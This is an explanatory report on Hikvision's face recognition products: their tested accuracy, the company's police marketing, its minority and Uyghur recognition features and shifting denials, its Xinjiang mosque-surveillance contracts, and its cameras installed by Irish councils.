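In 2023, IPVM compared commercial face recognition systems from Hikvision, Avigilon, BriefCam, IronYun, Oosto, Rhombus, Turing and Verkada under conditions closer to those a customer would face. It varied the camera's tilt and the angle at which people approached, tested people wearing accessories and people in groups, and repeated the tests in normal, low and infrared light. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* reported large differences between the systems, with accuracy often below the 99% or more that vendors advertised.

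Mert Karakaya, a research engineer at IPVM, told Biometric Update that most errors arose when the camera captured the image, so the choice and position of the camera are critical. This agreed with a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security. The weaker systems had trouble capturing faces and getting enough pixels on them. Some did well with small watchlists but struggled with a library of nearly 2,500 faces.

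That last finding is a reason for caution about the storage capacities in Hikvision's product documents. A recorder that can store 100,000 face pictures may not search them accurately, because every added face is another chance of a false match. Biometric Update's public account does not give scores for individual vendors, so it does not show whether Hikvision's system was among those that struggled. The rankings are in IPVM's report for members.

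All of these Hikvision results predate the 2025 launch of DeepinViewX and AcuSeek, so they are not evidence for or against the company's claim that DeepinViewX cuts false alarms by 90%.

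## How Hikvision presented the products to police and cities

Hikvision sells city authorities and their police a surveillance package called Safe City. In its AI Cloud brochure, Hikvision said the package was for "municipal public security" and divided the work among the three layers. The edge nodes check identities, control entrances and inspect the undersides of vehicles. Servers in the edge domain handle "personnel surveillance", vehicle surveillance and video investigation. The cloud center handles "precaution and prediction" and "relationship mining".

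Hikvision did not explain in the brochure what the system predicts, how it does so or how often it is right. It had made a similar promise in 2017, when it wrote that deep learning was starting to let security staff "predict problems before they happen". The closest its sales material comes to describing a method is the high-frequency alarm for spotting a "potential criminal", which only counts how often a person appears.

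In its 2017 international deep-learning brochure, Hikvision promoted its products for locating fugitives and finding lost people. The US edition, *Deeper Intelligence. Deeper Surveillance* (2018), omits both uses, along with the Safe City page and face recognition. It instead covers reducing false alarms, reading number plates, searching by clothing colour and counting visitors to supermarkets and museums. Hikvision may have thought the police uses would be unpopular in the US, or it may not have had those functions ready to sell there.

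Hikvision sold many of the same functions to ordinary businesses. In training slides from about 2020, it suggested searching by face in shopping malls and business parks as well as on "key streets", and using face recognition to take attendance in offices and classrooms. It said the personal archive, which keeps a file of sightings for everyone the cameras capture, was for "facilitating people management", a purpose that could apply to landlords as well as police.

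Hikvision's international marketing in 2025 was milder. Its examples for the AcuSeek recorder were an investigator searching for a "black SUV with round headlights", traffic officers looking for scooters on restricted roads, and residents looking for lost pets. That September, Hikvision added the same search to its management software and gave the examples of finding lost property in shops and building workers without helmets. The examples also included community security with "threat detection", but none referred to potential criminals.

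### The AI Cloud summit of 2018

More than 2,000 people attended the AI Cloud World Summit in Hangzhou on 30 and 31 March 2018, according to Hikvision (2018), which organised it. Microsoft was among the guests, and speakers from Intel and from two video software makers, Milestone Systems and Axxonsoft, gave keynotes as Hikvision's strategic partners. Yunhe Pan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering talked about demand from smart cities and medicine, and an analyst from the research firm IHS Markit talked about moving video analysis into cameras. Hu Yangzhong promised to open the AI Cloud software, the training system and Hikvision's data-labelling services to partners.

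Hikvision left one demonstration out of its write-up. On 8 May, IPVM reported that a video from the summit showed software with a "minorities" category. The US-government-funded broadcaster Voice of America also reported on it on 16 June. By then the passage was no longer in the summit video, although a copy of the original survived, according to Security Today's *AI, Racial Profiling Put Credibility at Risk* (2018). Hikvision declined to comment to the magazine.

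### Minority recognition and Hikvision's answers

Minority recognition is software that labels a face as belonging to an ethnic minority. Some versions name the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people of northwestern China whom the Chinese authorities have detained in large numbers since 2016. The software at the summit sorted people only into minority or not. A camera on Hikvision's Chinese website went further. According to IPVM (2019), the product page listed these among the things the camera could recognise:

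- sex
- ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han"
- skin colour, "such as white, yellow, or black"
- glasses, masks, hats and beards

Hikvision claimed an accuracy of at least 90% for the whole list. It did not say how it had measured this, and for ethnicity the figure would be poor even if true. Suppose police in an eastern Chinese city run the software on 100,000 passers-by, of whom 100 are Uyghurs, and it correctly classifies 90% of Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else. It would label 90 Uyghurs correctly and 9,990 other people as Uyghurs, so more than 99% of the people it labeled as Uyghurs would belong to some other group.

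The page had been online since at least April 2019, when Google first indexed it. When IPVM asked about it that November, Hikvision deleted the page and did not comment. IPVM reported in 2021 that Hikvision had later told the BBC the details were incorrect and had been uploaded "without appropriate review".

Hikvision gave a different answer to the Danish newspaper *Politiken* in 2020, saying that its recognition function "was not focused on any single ethnic group" and that it had removed the function through a firmware update. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* described this as the first time the company had directly acknowledged offering minority recognition. The only evidence Hikvision gave *Politiken* was an April 2019 *New York Times* article, which relied on an unnamed person who said that Hikvision "began phasing it out in 2018".

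Both answers can be true. A web page may describe a function that engineers have already removed, and "such as" can include other ethnic groups. IPVM suggested that Hikvision may instead have removed only the general minority label from the summit and said nothing about the version that named Uyghurs. Hikvision declined to clarify.

Later documents make the removal harder to believe. *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses* (2022), Healy's white paper for IPVM, reproduced a product page that Hikvision first posted in 2020 for a DeepinMind server. The server could record whether each person belonged to a minority (unknown, yes or no) and whether they had a beard. The page was new and described a server, so it can't have been an old camera description that nobody had updated. Hikvision was promoting the same product line abroad.

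Hikvision also said in July 2022 that it had stopped equipping its cameras with such software, according to The China Project. That December, the government of Chengmai County, on the southern island of Hainan, signed a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision products. The 85-page document listed Uyghur detection in the "standard configuration" of Hikvision's analysis software. The software could label a person as unknown, non-minority or Uyghur, Candid.Technology reported.

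The China Project later corrected its article to say that the contract had not gone directly to Hikvision. The term "standard configuration" suggests that the function came with the product and was not a special order, although a supplier could in principle have copied an old specification into the contract. IPVM asked Hikvision about it and got no reply.

In October 2023, IPVM found minority recognition in the programming guide for iSecure Center, a Hikvision platform in China that handles facial recognition, car parks and fever screening. The guide listed "isEthnic" as a field programmers could request, described in Chinese as "are they an ethnic minority". Rollet and Kashga (2023), in *China*, reported that Hikvision deleted the guide after IPVM contacted the company on 20 October, but again did not reply.

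A field in a programming guide is weaker evidence than a product page. It shows that the platform had a place for a value, but not that any current camera could supply one, because programmers often keep old fields so that older equipment still works.

Hikvision may also have included the field to comply with police standards, but that is a weak defense because the company helped write them. Healy listed it as a co-author of three Chinese standards, one national and two local, that include ethnicity among the data a surveillance system can hold. Police could fill the field from identity cards, which record a person's ethnicity in China. One of the standards, for industrial parks in Shenzhen, dates from 2020, two years after the supposed phase-out began, and lists ethnicity among the face data from video surveillance. Healy also quoted tenders from three other parts of China in which police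 asked for Uyghur recognition by name.

Hikvision had advertised something similar in Europe. In 2022 *The Guardian* found a brochure on its website that offered "optional demographic profiling facial analysis algorithms" for gender, "race/ethnicity" and age, in partnership with the British start-up FaiceTech. Tech Monitor reported that Hikvision removed the brochure and said it had never sold the technology to UK clients. FaiceTech denied working directly with Hikvision.

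IPVM, which Hikvision has accused of bias and "cyberbullying", made most of these discoveries. Its tone is openly hostile to the company, but its evidence consists largely of contracts and Hikvision's own web pages. The Internet Archive kept copies of both the 2019 camera page and the DeepinMind server page.

### What Xinjiang authorities ordered

In 2017 Hikvision agreed five surveillance projects with public security authorities in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, worth RMB 1.86 billion in total. These were public-private partnerships, in which Hikvision would design, build and finance each system and then operate it for years before handing it over. Healy compiled the terms:

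| Place | Value (US$ million) | Planned end of operation | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pishan County | 53 | 2040 | County-wide face recognition, mosques, a detention camp |
| Moyu County | 46 | 2035 | About 35,000 cameras, 967 mosques, a detention camp |
| Yutian County | 58 | 2034 | Safe City policing system, mosques, a detention camp |
| Urumqi high-tech zone | 73 | 2028 | About 30,000 cameras, police checkpoints, drones |
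| Lop County | 55 | Not given | County-wide surveillance, an analysis centre |

The projects in Yutian and Urumqi had "Safe City" in their names. The brochure uses the term for "availability, reliability, and stability" in a city's public security. The Yutian project included cameras in mosques and equipment for playing video sermons there.

The best-documented order came from Moyu County, which Uyghurs call Qaraqash. The tender was for 4,835 cameras around all 967 mosques in the county, or five per mosque, according to Setiwaldi (2023) in *Surveillance Tech Series*, a briefing for the Uyghur Human Rights Project. Some were face recognition cameras and others were ordinary ones. Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system* suggests that each mosque was probably to have one face recognition camera at the entrance and four ordinary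 cameras. The tender also included six panoramic cameras for a detention camp and a video system to broadcast official sermons.

The officials who wrote the tender justified it by saying that the area was 97% Uyghur and had a "strong religious atmosphere" that required "prevention and control". Minority recognition would add little there, because almost everyone would get the same label. Face recognition at a mosque door is far more useful to the police, since it can give them a list of who attends.

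The tender shows what the county ordered. Hikvision told the news agency AFP in 2018 that it would continue the project but would not give details, so it is less clear how much the company installed in Moyu or what police did with the matches. Evidence of installation and use comes from elsewhere in Xinjiang, where the BBC filmed a Hikvision camera at a camp in 2019 and a travel blogger's 2021 video shows more at several other sites.

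Ovalbek Turdakun, a former detainee, has described how guards used Hikvision cameras to watch him and his 22 cellmates around the clock. The guards ordered them through a loudspeaker to stop talking and made them ask the camera for permission to use the toilet. All of this could be done with live video and a loudspeaker, without deep learning.

Hikvision has said it doesn't know how customers use its products. In 2021 it told Fraser Sampson, then the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, that "operational matters are not within our remit". Sampson replied that the Xinjiang contracts expressly made operational matters part of Hikvision's remit. He had also asked whether Hikvision's cameras were in the Xinjiang camps, and told BBC News (*CCTV watchdog criticises Hikvision Uyghur response*, 2021) that a company with no involvement would be "very keen to say so".

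Hikvision's main defence is a review by Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues whom it hired in 2019. He concluded that Hikvision had not entered the five projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses". The company has published that conclusion but not the full report. Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023) reported a recording in which Prosper said that the Moyu contract "identified Uyghurs" as a group, and that he had told Hikvision "there's some flags you should have looked at".

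Prosper also said that Hikvision had built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government meant to use them, but he offered no documents to support this. If he is right, Hikvision didn't carry out the operating role in its contracts. Even so, Hikvision agreed to put cameras on 967 mosques, so it knew they would film the people who go there.

Police elsewhere in China bought face recognition on similar terms. In Shanghe County, in the eastern province of Shandong, Hikvision won a 12-year partnership worth about $33 million, according to Biometric Update's *Hikvision to deploy 1,900 cameras with face biometrics*. The police planned to use face recognition on all roughly 1,900 cameras and to connect cameras in private places.

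### What Irish councils installed

Irish public bodies have bought Hikvision cameras with some of the same functions, but say they have not switched those functions on. In July 2025, The Journal's *Thousands of controversial Chinese surveillance cameras installed in public places across Ireland* counted more than 700 of the cameras at the few councils that could give exact numbers. Meath had 288, Kilkenny 151 and Cavan 135, some of them in a courthouse and a museum.

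Dún Laoghaire-Rathdown, a council in the Dublin area, had installed models with "smart facial detection" and "behaviour analysis" but said neither function was active. Six other councils had similar cameras and also denied using built-in face recognition. Detecting a face is only the first step in recognising it, so some of these models may need a recorder or server to identify anyone. The Journal did not report any outside check of the settings. Hikvision told The Journal that it makes the cameras but "does not decide where to install or maintain devices".

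IPVM had earlier reported on Ireland's new national children's hospital, which chose an all-Hikvision system with specialised face recognition cameras, according to Broadsheet. The building was not yet in use, so the choice is evidence of an order but not of face recognition being used on patients.

Less is known about the Irish police, the Garda Síochána. Some Garda stations have Hikvision cameras, and in 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked whether any could recognise faces. The Irish Times' *Chinese cameras used in Garda stations across Ireland despite national security concerns* (2023) reports that the force referred questions to the Office of Public Works, which manages security systems in state buildings. In 2025 that office refused to discuss security matters, but its specification for government CCTV still listed Hikvision as one of three permitted brands.

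Even if a council leaves a camera's face functions off, other software could later search the recorded video. In June 2026, the upper house of the Irish parliament was debating a bill to let the Garda use face recognition on recorded footage, according to Biometric Update's *Irish regulators clash over legal terms in bill on police use*. If the bill becomes law, the camera's make and settings will matter less than whether the police can get the recording.
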